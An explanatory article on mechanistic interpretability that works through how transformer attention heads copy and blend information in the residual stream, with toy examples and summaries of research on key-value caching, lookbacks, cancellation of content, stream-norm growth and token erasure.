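# Copying, moving and blending: what attention heads do with information in the residual stream

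## What an attention head reads and writes

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Attention heads let a model use one part of a text while it processes another. If a story names Alice in its first line and the model has to produce her name again forty words later, some head has to make information about the first "Alice" available at the later position.

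When an attention head reads information from one place, that information also stays where it was. What arrives elsewhere is close to intact only when the head reads almost entirely from a single place. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal computations to explain its behaviour, usually say that attention heads *move* information, which is misleading if taken literally. Writing out a head's arithmetic, which is short, clears up most of the confusion.

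### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A less common name such as "Ralph" may be one token when it follows a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it doesn't. Each token in a text has a position (first, second and so on), and at each position the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token during training.

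The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention part, which contains the heads, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Each part computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and most of the field has adopted the term. The stream at one position has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

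Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total out in full. At any one position, after layer ℓ:

stream = embedding + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer ℓ)

This equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers to keep them in a convenient range. Barez and colleagues also leave it out, reasoning that for a fixed input it is close to a linear adjustment plus one scaling factor, and that neighbouring weights can absorb most of that. The simplification suits models that normalise a copy of the stream just before each part reads it. The 2017 transformer normalised the sum itself after every addition, so its stream is a plain running total except for the repeated rescaling.

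### One head, step by step

The heads in a layer work in parallel. The 2017 transformer had eight per attention layer. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. Its language part has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in all. Each head has its own four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which stay fixed after training.

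An attention head reads the residual stream at *source positions* and adds its output to the stream at a *destination position*. We write x_i for the stream at destination position i and x_j for the stream at a source position j. The head computes its output at i in six steps.

1. **Score.** The head multiplies the destination's stream by W_Q to get a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and each source's stream by W_K to get a key, k_j = W_K x_j. The score of source j is the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of their length d: s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d. In models that generate text from left to right, a destination can read only itself and earlier positions, so the model sets all later scores to minus infinity.
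2. **Softmax.** The head turns scores into *attention weights* by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im). The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, for instance, give weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
3. **Value vector.** The head multiplies each source's stream by W_V. The result, v_j = W_V x_j, is the content that source j has to offer to this head.
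4. **Weighted sum.** The head multiplies every value vector by its weight and adds them up: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. **Output matrix.** The head multiplies this single vector by W_O, which brings it back to the size of the residual stream.
6. **Addition.** The model adds the result to the stream at the destination.

All six fit on one line:

new x_i = x_i + Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

W_O and W_V always occur together here, so we can treat their product as a single linear map, the *OV map*, from the content at a source to what the head writes. A head cannot pass on everything at a source because a value vector is smaller than the stream vector it is computed from (64 numbers versus 512 in the 2017 model). Because the map is linear, the head writes the same vector whether it mixes the sources first and then transforms the result, as in the steps above, or transforms each source's content first and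 then mixes.

The formula also separates two things that the word "attention" often covers. The weights A_ij determine how much of each source goes into the sum, and the head computes them afresh for every text. The OV map determines what is taken from each source, and it is the same map for every source and every text. Elhage and colleagues treat this separation as the main thing to learn about heads. To illustrate it, they imagine running a model once, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified models they were studying, which have attention but no MLPs, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so all the context-dependent behaviour was in the weights.

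A full attention layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. Vaswani and colleagues instead described joining the heads' weighted sums into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two descriptions are equivalent by splitting that matrix into one block per head. The sum is more convenient for interpretability because it shows what each head contributes to the stream.

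### Where the word "moving" comes from

Describing attention heads as moving information owes a good deal to a passage in the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who write: "The fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." Their next sentence is more exact. It describes a head as *reading* from one token's stream and *writing* the result into a different token's stream, and reading something does not usually remove it. A few lines later, they rewrite the head's computation as a product of two parts and say that the first part, the table of attention weights A, "mixes across tokens". They plainly knew what the arithmetic does and used "moving" to summarize it.

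Later writers have kept all of this vocabulary. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an introduction for philosophers, Beckmann and Queloz explain that the attention score determines how much of a source's value is "copied and added" to the current token's stream. The caption to their diagram of the same operation calls the result "a blend of relevant information from other tokens". About a page later, they describe heads as "moving feature activations across residual streams". Taken literally, these are three different operations, but they use all three to describe the same six steps.

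Researchers still describe attention as moving information. Gandikota and colleagues found that, at one token, their image model identifies which part of a picture a question refers to, and that it uses the result at a later token. They infer that some heads at the later token must fetch the result, since attention "is the only component that moves information between tokens". The inference is sound, and the reason it is sound shows in what sense "moves" is accurate.

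Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, spell out the reason. They wanted to know which parts of a prompt a model's output depends on. In an ordinary transformer, normalisation and MLPs handle each position on its own, so if a change at one position makes any difference at another, attention must have carried it. They also derive how a small change at a source reaches a head's output at a later destination. It has two routes. One goes through the value vector, which changes what the source contributes. The other goes through the key, which changes the scores and so shifts weight between the sources. The effect by either route is proportional to the attention weight, so a head that gives a source a weight of zero passes on no small change from it. (Some newer models replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which also carry information along the text, and for those models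 "only attention" is false.)

The phrase "moves information between tokens" is accurate as a claim about dependence, meaning that what is at the source affects the destination. But "moves" also wrongly implies that the information leaves the source and arrives unmixed.

### Copy, move and blend

Three definitions keep these questions apart. Each depends only on what the operation leaves behind at the source and at the destination.

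- To **copy** is to write one source's content at the destination, possibly transformed, while the source keeps its own.
- To **move** is to write that content at the destination and also to remove it from the source, because of the copying.
- To **blend** is to write a weighted sum of content from several sources.

The words "possibly transformed" make this sense of copying deliberately broad. Elhage and colleagues looked for a test of whether a head copies, but reported that they could not settle on the right notion of copying. Some heads make the model more likely to produce the token they read as its next word, which anyone would call copying. In somewhat larger models, they also saw heads that pick up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, and these too seemed to them to be copying in a meaningful sense. A definition that required an exact duplicate would exclude nearly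 everything a head does, because the OV map almost always changes the form of what it passes on.

A toy model illustrates the differences. Suppose the text has three tokens, "Alice", "Bob" and "to", and the residual stream has six numbers per position. The first three record the position's own token: (1, 0, 0) for Alice, (0, 1, 0) for Bob and (0, 0, 1) for "to". The last three start at zero and can hold a token that a head copies from another position. There is no normalisation. The head's W_V picks out the first three numbers of a stream, and its W_O puts three numbers into the last three places. The OV map therefore turns Alice's stream, (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0), into (0, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0), where the semicolon separates the two halves.

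Let "to" be the destination. If the head gives the three tokens weights of (1, 0, 0), all of its attention is on Alice. It adds (0, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0) to the stream at "to", which becomes (0, 0, 1; 1, 0, 0). The position still records that its own token is "to", and it now also records Alice. This is a copy. (Softmax reaches weights of exactly 1 and 0 only in the limit, so a real head can at best come very close.)

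Now let the weights be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with the last tenth going to the word "to" itself. The value vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their weighted sum is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so the stream at "to" becomes (0, 0, 1; 0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The last three numbers match no token in the text, because they are a mixture of mostly Alice, some Bob and a little of "to".

| Operation | Stream at "Alice" afterwards | Stream at "to" afterwards |
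|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1; 0, 0, 0) |
| Copy, weights (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1; 1, 0, 0) |
| Blend, weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1; 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Move of Alice | (0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1; 1, 0, 0) |

A move differs from a copy only in the middle column, where Alice's position has gone to zero, and a blend differs from a copy only in the last column. So whether the source keeps its content and whether the destination receives a mixture are independent questions. One could imagine a head that did both, writing a blend at "to" and wiping all three sources afterwards. The one-line formula doesn't include wiping, because it adds a term at the destination and subtracts nothing from x_j.

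The table is simplified to follow only what the head does at "to". A real head runs at every position, so it would also add something to the stream at "Alice", where it can read only "Alice" itself. The example omits that addition because it is the same whether or not "to" reads from "Alice".

Only copying and blending actually occur, and copying is the extreme case of blending. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes attention as "soft selection", which need not select exactly one source, and suggests that this may help when several readings of a text remain plausible or when the relevant information is spread over several positions. Vaswani and colleagues had already noted that averaging over positions reduces what they called effective resolution. They gave this as a reason for using several heads, since different heads can put their weight in different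 places.

Theorists also divide the stream into separate parts, like the two halves of the toy stream. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes out the stream at one position after two heads have acted in turn, each reading a single source at full weight. After the first head, the stream is a sum of four vectors: the position's own token embedding, a vector that encodes its place in the text, and the same two items from the source, multiplied by that head's W_V and output matrix. The second head reads a different source, whose stream has also grown to four vectors by then, so the total comes to eight. Each head rotates the vectors it adds so that they occupy a separate part of the space, where a third head could find them. The second source's own token embedding is now present in its original form at the source and in rotated form at the destination.

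## Why reading leaves the source position unchanged

The formula for an attention head adds a term at the destination and leaves the source unchanged. All the heads in a layer start from the same input, so what one head writes can't affect what another reads in that layer.

In a model that generates text from left to right, content can't be moved in two stages, with one layer copying it and a later layer removing it from the source because it was copied. Suppose a head at "to" copies content from the earlier position "Alice" in layer 5. The position of "Alice" gets its own update in layer 6, but that update can't depend on what "to" copied, because the causal mask prevents every position from reading later ones. This can be proved layer by layer.

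1. Before the first layer, the stream at position j holds the embedding of token j and, in some models, a vector for its place in the text. Neither depends on any later token.
2. Suppose that after some layer, the streams at positions 1 to j depend only on tokens 1 to j. In the next layer, the mask gives every position after j a score of minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so these positions get a weight of exactly zero, and the heads at j write a sum over positions 1 to j only. Normalisation and the MLP work on each position separately and bring in nothing from elsewhere.
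3. So after that layer, too, the stream at j depends only on tokens 1 to j. The same step then applies to the next layer, and so on to the last.

Pakniyat (2026) gives this proof in full, including normalisation and bias terms, in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, and calls the result causal prefix invariance. Adding a token to the end of a text leaves the stream at every earlier position unchanged at every layer. In the toy example, the stream at "Alice" is the same whether "to" reads it, reads "Bob" instead, or isn't in the text.

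The source position can still lose content when its own later updates cancel what earlier ones wrote, but this would happen even if no later position read from it.

### One source, many readers

Reading doesn't use up the information at the source, so any number of heads can read it. In a left-to-right model with 1,152 heads, the first token of a 1,000-token text can be read more than a million times (1,000 positions times 1,152 heads). Each head reads the source's residual stream as it is at the start of that head's layer, so a head in layer 30 may read information that was absent at layer 5, and some of what was present at layer 5 may be gone.

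Chatbots depend on this to generate text at a reasonable speed. A model produces one token at a time, and without a *key-value cache* it would have to process the whole text again for each new one. With the cache, the model processes the prompt once and stores the key and value vectors of every position, for every head in every layer. For each new token it computes one query, key and value per head, reads the stored keys and values, and adds the new key and value to the cache. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) describes how a new token adds one row to the table of attention weights and leaves all the other entries unchanged. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads with keys and values of 64 numbers each, every token adds 18,432 numbers to the cache.

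If reading could change a source, the stored keys and values would go out of date and caching would change the model's answers. Pustovit (2026) in effect tested this directly in *Knowledge Packs*. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, first processed some retrieved paragraphs without a question. Pustovit saved the resulting cache, loaded it later and gave the model only the question. For comparison, the same models received the paragraphs and question together, as usual. Across 700 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that often requires combining facts from two passages, the two methods always produced identical output. Qwen answered 65.2% of the questions correctly with the paragraphs, by either method, and 28.4% without them, so the paragraphs were clearly being used. These source positions therefore held the same content whether or not the question was present when the model computed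 them.

The identity is mathematically exact but doesn't always hold exactly on real hardware. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared runs with and without a cache and found that, with 16-bit numbers, the generated text diverged for every model it examined. The two runs add the same numbers in a different order, and 16-bit rounding makes the result depend on that order. With 32-bit numbers, the divergence shrank by at least eight orders of magnitude. Pustovit probably saw no divergence because both methods generated their answers from a cache. This rounding effect doesn't depend on whether anything has read the source.

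### Lookbacks: fetching content from its original place

The causal mask guarantees that reading from a source position doesn't change it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that trained models make use of this on at least one kind of task. The models read from the source again later, although they could in principle copy everything important forward at once.

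Each story in the study has two characters, two containers and two drinks. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what one character believes a container holds, and the correct answer is "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it being filled. Most of the analysis concerns Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model that answered about 95% of such questions correctly when the characters couldn't see each other.

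The method was activation patching, which involves running the model on two stories and replacing one internal vector in the first run with the corresponding vector from the second. The most informative experiment patched the stream at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". The correct answer to the first story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The second story had different drinks and reversed the order of the characters and containers, so its correct answer, "tea", was the first drink mentioned.

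When the researchers patched the colon's stream at layers after 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, because the vector already contained the answer. But when they patched it at layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which is the correct answer to neither story. The researchers explain that at those layers the colon's stream contains a reference that amounts to "the first drink mentioned", and not yet a drink. When this reference is patched into the first run, it leads heads to the first drink of the first story, which is beer. So the drink was still at its original position, and heads copied it to the colon only between layers 52 and 56.

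Heads had already read that same position earlier. Prakash and colleagues argue that the model gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, a small piece of information that marks it as the first or second of its kind. The position of "coffee" holds the drink, the drink's own ordering ID, and copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs reach the colon too. They match the ones stored at "coffee", and the match leads a head to read the drink's ID from there. That ID then serves as the reference for the second read, of the drink itself, many layers later. The authors call this pattern a *lookback*. (They also write that "pointer copies" of the IDs "are moved" to the final token, so the usual vocabulary persists even here.)

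Two further experiments checked that the IDs exist in two copies. The researchers swapped the IDs at the characters and containers in the story. When they kept the streams at the drinks fixed, the model's answer changed to the other drink, most clearly at layers 20 to 34. When they let those streams update too, the effect largely disappeared. We'd expect this if one source supplies both copies, because changing the source changes both and they still match.

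In another experiment, some stories included a sentence saying that one character could see the other's actions. Patching that sentence alone changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question alone changed it after layer 31. Neither patch worked alone between those layers. Patching both places together worked at every layer from 10 onwards. The likely explanation is that both places held a copy of the information, which therefore stayed in the sentence, and that a head could find its target only if the copies matched. It is less certain what the head then fetches.

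The evidence is limited because the stories followed templates, the researchers used only those that the model answered correctly, and a check on an existing benchmark, BigToM, gave preliminary support at best. But the proposed reason for lookbacks is general. A left-to-right model processes a story before it reaches the question, so it can't tailor what it stores at the story's positions to that question. If it leaves content in place, along with something later heads can use to find it, it can still answer many possible questions. Outdated content also stays readable, which can cause errors.

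### Cache eviction and sliding windows

A source can become unreadable without being moved. The cache of keys and values grows with every token, and in long texts it takes up most of the memory a running model needs. Engineers therefore use *eviction*, which deletes some of the stored keys and values. *KeyDiff* (2025) and *DropKV* (2026) both propose ways to choose which ones to delete, and KeyDiff bases its choice on how similar the keys are to each other. No later position can read a deleted entry, but the software that runs the model deletes it, not an attention head, and writes nothing at any destination. A policy of deleting the entries that later positions seldom read would be nearly the opposite of moving, because it would keep the content that heads had copied most.

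Sliding windows have a similar effect. In a layer with a window of 1,000 tokens, the mask blocks everything further back as well as everything ahead. The stream at an old position is unchanged, but new positions can't read it in that layer. They may still get its content indirectly, because a position inside the window may hold a copy from an earlier layer.

Cutting off the beginning of the text is more drastic because it also removes the second-hand copies. Pakniyat models a system that keeps only the most recent tokens (1,024 for GPT-2 small) and computes the next one from those alone. The model therefore recomputes every remaining stream as if the text had started at the cut. Causal prefix invariance applies when tokens are added to the end of a text, not when they are removed from the front.

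### What a literal move would need

A system moves information, rather than copying it, when reading the information causes the source to lose it. If the source would have lost it anyway, the system has copied something that later disappeared.

Some neural networks do have an erase operation. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a network, the controller, to a separate memory, a table in which each row is a vector. A read head gives each row a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the rows. This is the same blend that an attention head computes, without the value and output matrices, and it leaves the memory unchanged.

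Writing is a separate operation with two stages. A write head has its own weights w(i) over the rows, an erase vector e and an add vector a. For each row M(i):

- Erase: M(i) becomes M(i) × (1 − w(i) e), element by element.
- Add: the head then adds w(i) a to the result.

Suppose the row for Alice is (1, 0, 0). With a weight of 1, an erase vector of (1, 1, 1) and an add vector of zeros, the row becomes (0, 0, 0). With a weight of 0.7 it becomes (0.3, 0, 0), so a blurred write head erases only partly. The elements of a real erase vector lie strictly between 0 and 1, so complete erasure is a limit. A controller could therefore move Alice's content by using one head to read her row, a write head to erase it, and another write head to add the content to an empty row. Reading alone still erases nothing, and the controller has to issue the erasure separately. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*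 (2026) keeps this design and applies the erasures of all write heads before any of the additions.

An attention head can do only the adding part of that write operation. It could cancel content by adding the negative of that content, but only at its destination position.

Attention heads move information in the sense in which programmers have long used the word "move", which is to copy. On Intel and AMD processors, for example, the MOV instruction copies a value from one place to another and leaves the original unchanged.

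### Models in which a source can respond to its reader

The second half of the proof depends on the causal mask, which bidirectional models lack. In these models, such as the encoder half of the original 2017 transformer, every position can read every other. Reading a source position still can't affect it within the same layer, but it can in the next.

The toy example shows that this is enough for a literal move. In the first layer, a head at "to" copies Alice, so the stream at "to" becomes (0, 0, 1; 1, 0, 0). In the second layer, a head at "Alice" puts all its attention on "to". Its OV map takes the last three numbers of what it reads, reverses their sign and writes them into the first three places. This adds (−1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) to the stream at "Alice", which becomes all zeros. If "to" had not copied Alice, its last three numbers would have been zero and the second head would have subtracted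 nothing, so the erasure depends on the read. To leave the other positions unchanged, the second head must attend from them only to positions whose last three numbers are zero, which is possible with suitable query and key matrices. In a causal model the second step fails because "Alice" can't read a later token.

The available evidence on whether any trained model does this is indirect. The best place to look is diffusion language models, which start from a row of placeholder tokens and fill them in over many steps, in a flexible order. Most of them are bidirectional. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) explains that in these models each newly generated token changes the keys and values at all positions, so an exact cache is impossible.

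Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *dKV-Cache*, measured the size of these changes in the diffusion model LLaDA as it generated 128 tokens in 128 steps. Keys and values stayed very similar from one step to the next. A position's keys and values changed most when the model replaced the placeholder there with an actual token, and they were fairly stable after that.

This shows that sources in such models respond slightly to later events elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out read-then-erase. The model starts again from the token embeddings at every step, so content erased in layer 10 would be back at the start of the next step, and a model that erased it every time would still look stable from step to step. A proper test would block one head's read of a source and check, within the same step, whether the source kept content that it would otherwise have lost.

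Approximate caching also hints that diffusion language models don't depend heavily on source positions changing in response to the positions that read them. Ma and colleagues stored a token's keys and values one step after the model had filled it in, and reused them afterwards. Generation became 2 to 10 times faster, usually with little loss of quality. *Accelerating Diffusion LLMs via Adaptive Parallel Decoding* (2025) recomputed keys and values only for tokens near the most recently generated ones and also reported very little loss of accuracy. Stored keys and values can't change in response to later reads, so if the models relied heavily on such changes, caching should have reduced quality more.

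Some diffusion models restore part of the causal order by generating text in blocks, with bidirectional attention inside each block but no access to later blocks. *Fast-dVLA* (2026), which adapts a robot-control model to this scheme, found that a block's keys and values stay fixed once the model has finished it. The original proof therefore applies again between blocks.

### When no separate source remains

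Recurrent layers are another exception. They keep a single state of fixed size and update it with each token, so later tokens can read only that state. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) studies this alternative to a growing cache in block-based diffusion models.

Linear attention, by contrast, drops the softmax. In its simplest form, each token j adds the product of its value and its key to one matrix, S, so the values are blended in storage before any later position reads them. When a later position applies its query q to S, it gets Σ_j (k_j · q) v_j, a weighted sum of all the values so far. Suppose Alice's key is (1, 0) and Bob's is (0.6, 0.8). The query (1, 0) then returns all of Alice's value plus 0.6 of Bob's, while the query (1, −0.75) returns only Alice's. But once there are more tokens than numbers in a key, no set of queries can isolate every token's value.

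Even so, reading doesn't remove anything from S. Many recurrent layers also shrink the old state as they add each new token, like the "forget gates" that inspired the erase step of the Neural Turing Machine. Alice's share of the state therefore fades as the text goes on, whether or not a later position has read it.

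## How content at a position is later overwritten

In a left-to-right model, only a position's own later updates can change what it holds, and every update is an addition. Elhage and colleagues concluded, "Once added, information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it." (A subspace is a set of directions in the stream, such as the last three places in the toy example.) A layer can delete information by adding a vector that cancels one already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out this exception and goes too far in treating addition as a guarantee that the model preserves information.

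### Deletion by adding the negative

In the toy example, the stream at "to" was (0, 0, 1; 1, 0, 0) after a head had copied Alice. Suppose that in a later layer another head at "to" puts all its attention on "to" itself, and its OV map reverses the signs of the last three numbers and writes them back in the same places. The head adds (0, 0, 0; −1, 0, 0), so the stream becomes (0, 0, 1; 0, 0, 0), as if no head had copied Alice. If the head put only 0.8 of its attention on "to" and the rest on tokens whose last three numbers are zero, 0.2 of Alice would remain. A layer can also replace Alice with Bob in one step by adding (0, 0, 0; −1, 1, 0).

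Elhage and colleagues expected models to delete information from the residual stream because space there is scarce. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that could have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. They also saw hints of deletion in trained weights. Some neurons write nearly the opposite of what they respond to, and some heads attend mostly to their own position and have OV maps that reverse much of what they read, as in the toy example. But weights alone don't show how much a model deletes when it runs.

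Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured this overwriting in gelu-4l, a small language model with four layers of eight heads. They used the *projection ratio*, a · b / |b|², to track how much of each component's output b remained in the later residual stream a. The ratio is 1 when all of b is still present and 0 when none of it is. Across 300 samples of the model's training text, the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, kept a ratio of about 1 until layer 2 (the third layer, counting from 0), then dropped to 0.12 after that layer's attention.

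Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. The median projection ratio of their combined output was −0.907, so they typically removed about 91% of what L0H2 had written. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

To test whether the six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output only from the streams that those heads use to compute their value vectors. The ratio after layer 2's attention then stayed at 0.91. The heads therefore compute most of the cancelling vector from L0H2's output.

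Overwriting matters for *direct logit attribution*, a common method that estimates a component's effect on the model's output by applying the final output matrix directly to what the component wrote. The method assumes that later layers don't change that vector. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it estimates that L0H2 raises the score of "bottom" relative to "top". But when the researchers gave L0H2 unrelated text, the estimate stayed the same, so the head can't have been using the words about the cupboard.

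That result also limits what we can conclude about content from the study. If L0H2 writes much the same thing whatever the text, the six heads may be deleting something closer to a constant than to a record of Alice. Janiak and colleagues caution that they studied one head in one model.

There is some evidence that larger models delete the identity of tokens. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters for MLP neurons that respond to only a few tokens, usually variants of one word. They found 5,351 in the largest model. One responds to "weather", and the vector it writes makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next token and "weather" less likely. Over 80% of these neurons also make the tokens that activate them less likely to come next.

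Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes the current token, and reject the older view that later additions merely obscure it. But the neurons involved could instead be there to stop the model from repeating a word, which is useful in itself. The direction in which a neuron writes also doesn't show how much of the token's identity remains afterwards.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the stream it is added to, in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. After the first few layers, the output of most layers in the first half of the network pointed partly against the stream. The researchers interpret this as erasing. In the second half, the output pointed partly in the same direction as the stream. The measure is crude, as the researchers acknowledge, because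 it misses new content written at right angles to the stream. It would also count a layer that shrank the whole stream by a tenth as erasing, although the next normalisation would undo the change.

### Fading without deletion

Content can also fade while its vector stays the same. In most current models, each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so the layer's output depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out. If normalisation scales every stream to length 1, the normalised copy of (0, 0, 1; 1, 0, 0) is about (0, 0, 0.71; 0.71, 0, 0). If a layer then adds (0, 0, 0; 0, 5, 0), the stream becomes (0, 0, 1; 1, 5, 0), and its normalised copy is about (0, 0, 0.19; 0.19, 0.96, 0). Alice's number in the stream is still 1, but later layers now read it as about 0.19 instead of 0.71.

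Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm of the residual stream in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers it grows by a factor of about 4.9, so if a head writes a vector at layer 5 and nothing changes it afterwards, the vector's share of the stream falls to about a fifth of its original value by layer 41.

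Their tentative explanation is that overshadowing old content is easier for a model than cancelling it. In the toy example, a head that reads 0.71 for Alice must multiply that value by 1.41 to remove Alice completely. If the stream is (0, 0, 1; 1, 5, 0), the same head reads 0.19 and removes only 0.27, leaving 0.73. Exact cancellation therefore works only if the stream's length is predictable. The heads in gelu-4l show that a model can at least come close to exact cancellation. Heimersheim and Turner also found models in which the stream gets shorter in some layers, and suggest that cancellation may be the reason.

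It isn't settled why the stream grows. *LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes that the growth encodes a layer's depth in the network, based on learned scaling weights that change systematically with depth in 16 models.

The residual stream's length would grow somewhat in any case. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers L layers that each add an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up on average, so the stream's length is about √L. After 100 layers it is about 10, so a single layer would have to write a vector about ten times as long as the earlier ones to overwrite the stream.

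Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layer outputs shrink sharply relative to the residual stream near the middle of the network and grow again only in the last few layers. Content that survives the first half should therefore be fairly safe from overwriting for many layers. This fits the lookback experiments, in which heads in a similar 80-layer model could still read a drink from its original position after layer 52.

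In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested how well content persists in the residual stream of a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 small. He added an artificial vector to the stream at 10% of positions and compared the final stream with that of an unaltered run. The cosine between the vector and the resulting change would be 1 if the vector arrived unchanged and had no other effects. The measured cosine was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2, and between 0.33 and 0.81 for vectors added before layer 11, depending on the kind of vector.

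A vector can still be present when the cosine is low, because later layers respond to it by adding vectors of their own. Nine layers after one vector was added, the cosine was 0.25. It would be that low if the whole vector had survived alongside responses about four times as long, which is mainly how Oskin interprets the fading.

### Designs that change how long content lasts

Some recent designs alter the residual path, mostly to make deep networks train better, and this also changes how long content lasts. *Learning in Compact Spaces* describes one proposal, which scales the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l so that deeper layers write less. If their outputs shrink in proportion, the squared length of the stream after 100 layers is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, instead of 100. The first layer's vector is then 0.44 times as long as the stream, rather than 0.1 times, so old content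 lasts longer.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) stores the stream's length separately from its direction, so a layer can change the direction as much late in the network as early on. A long stream therefore no longer protects old content. If every layer turned the stream by 20 degrees towards something new, for example, each would multiply the old content by cos 20°, or about 0.94, and less than half would remain after 12 layers. Content would then last only if later layers turned the stream less or wrote the content again.

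Other designs replace the single running total. Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams and mix them with learned weights between layers, so whether a vector persists depends on those weights as well as on what later layers add. Another approach lets a layer attend to the stored outputs of earlier layers at the same position. A later layer can then read a vector from the original output even if it has been cancelled in the stream.

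### Token erasure

The most direct evidence that models lose content about the text itself comes from words split into several tokens. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) examines how long the residual stream at the last token of such a word keeps a record of the word's tokens, in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

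They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that multiply an internal vector by a learned matrix to make a prediction. Each probe took the stream at one position and predicted the token at that position or at a nearby one, up to three places back. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and distance on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. They then tested the probes on more than 5,000 prompts about named subjects, such as *Star Wars*, and on more than 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

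At the last token of a name or word, the probes quickly became worse in the early layers at identifying that token and the ones before it. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names, and other tokens didn't show it. Feucht and colleagues call this effect *token erasure*. They suggest that the model is replacing the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

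A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) gives an example from four-layer models trained on arithmetic. In one condition, one type of probe couldn't find the digits of the answer at the equals sign, although the models did the task well.

The information may also have moved to different directions in the stream. In the toy example, a head at "Alice" that attends to itself could add (−1, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0), which gives (0, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0). A probe that had learned to use the first three numbers would no longer detect Alice, though the last three still encode her. Oskin reports something similar in his 12-layer model, where the bottom two layers remove the input token from its original directions and store it in others.

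Feucht and colleagues trained new probes for every layer, so they wouldn't be misled if the information moved to a different part of the residual stream at every token. They could be misled if it moved only at the ends of words and names, because a probe trained on ordinary text would mostly learn where the information is stored at other tokens. They checked that the names were no rarer than other sequences in the probes' training data, but that doesn't show where in the stream the information is.

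A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could help. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares such probes with linear ones on several newer models, including Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2. However, its probes test for the identity of the whole word, so they would not show whether a model had lost the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" while keeping "northeastern". Flexible probes may also compute the answer themselves instead of finding it in the stream.

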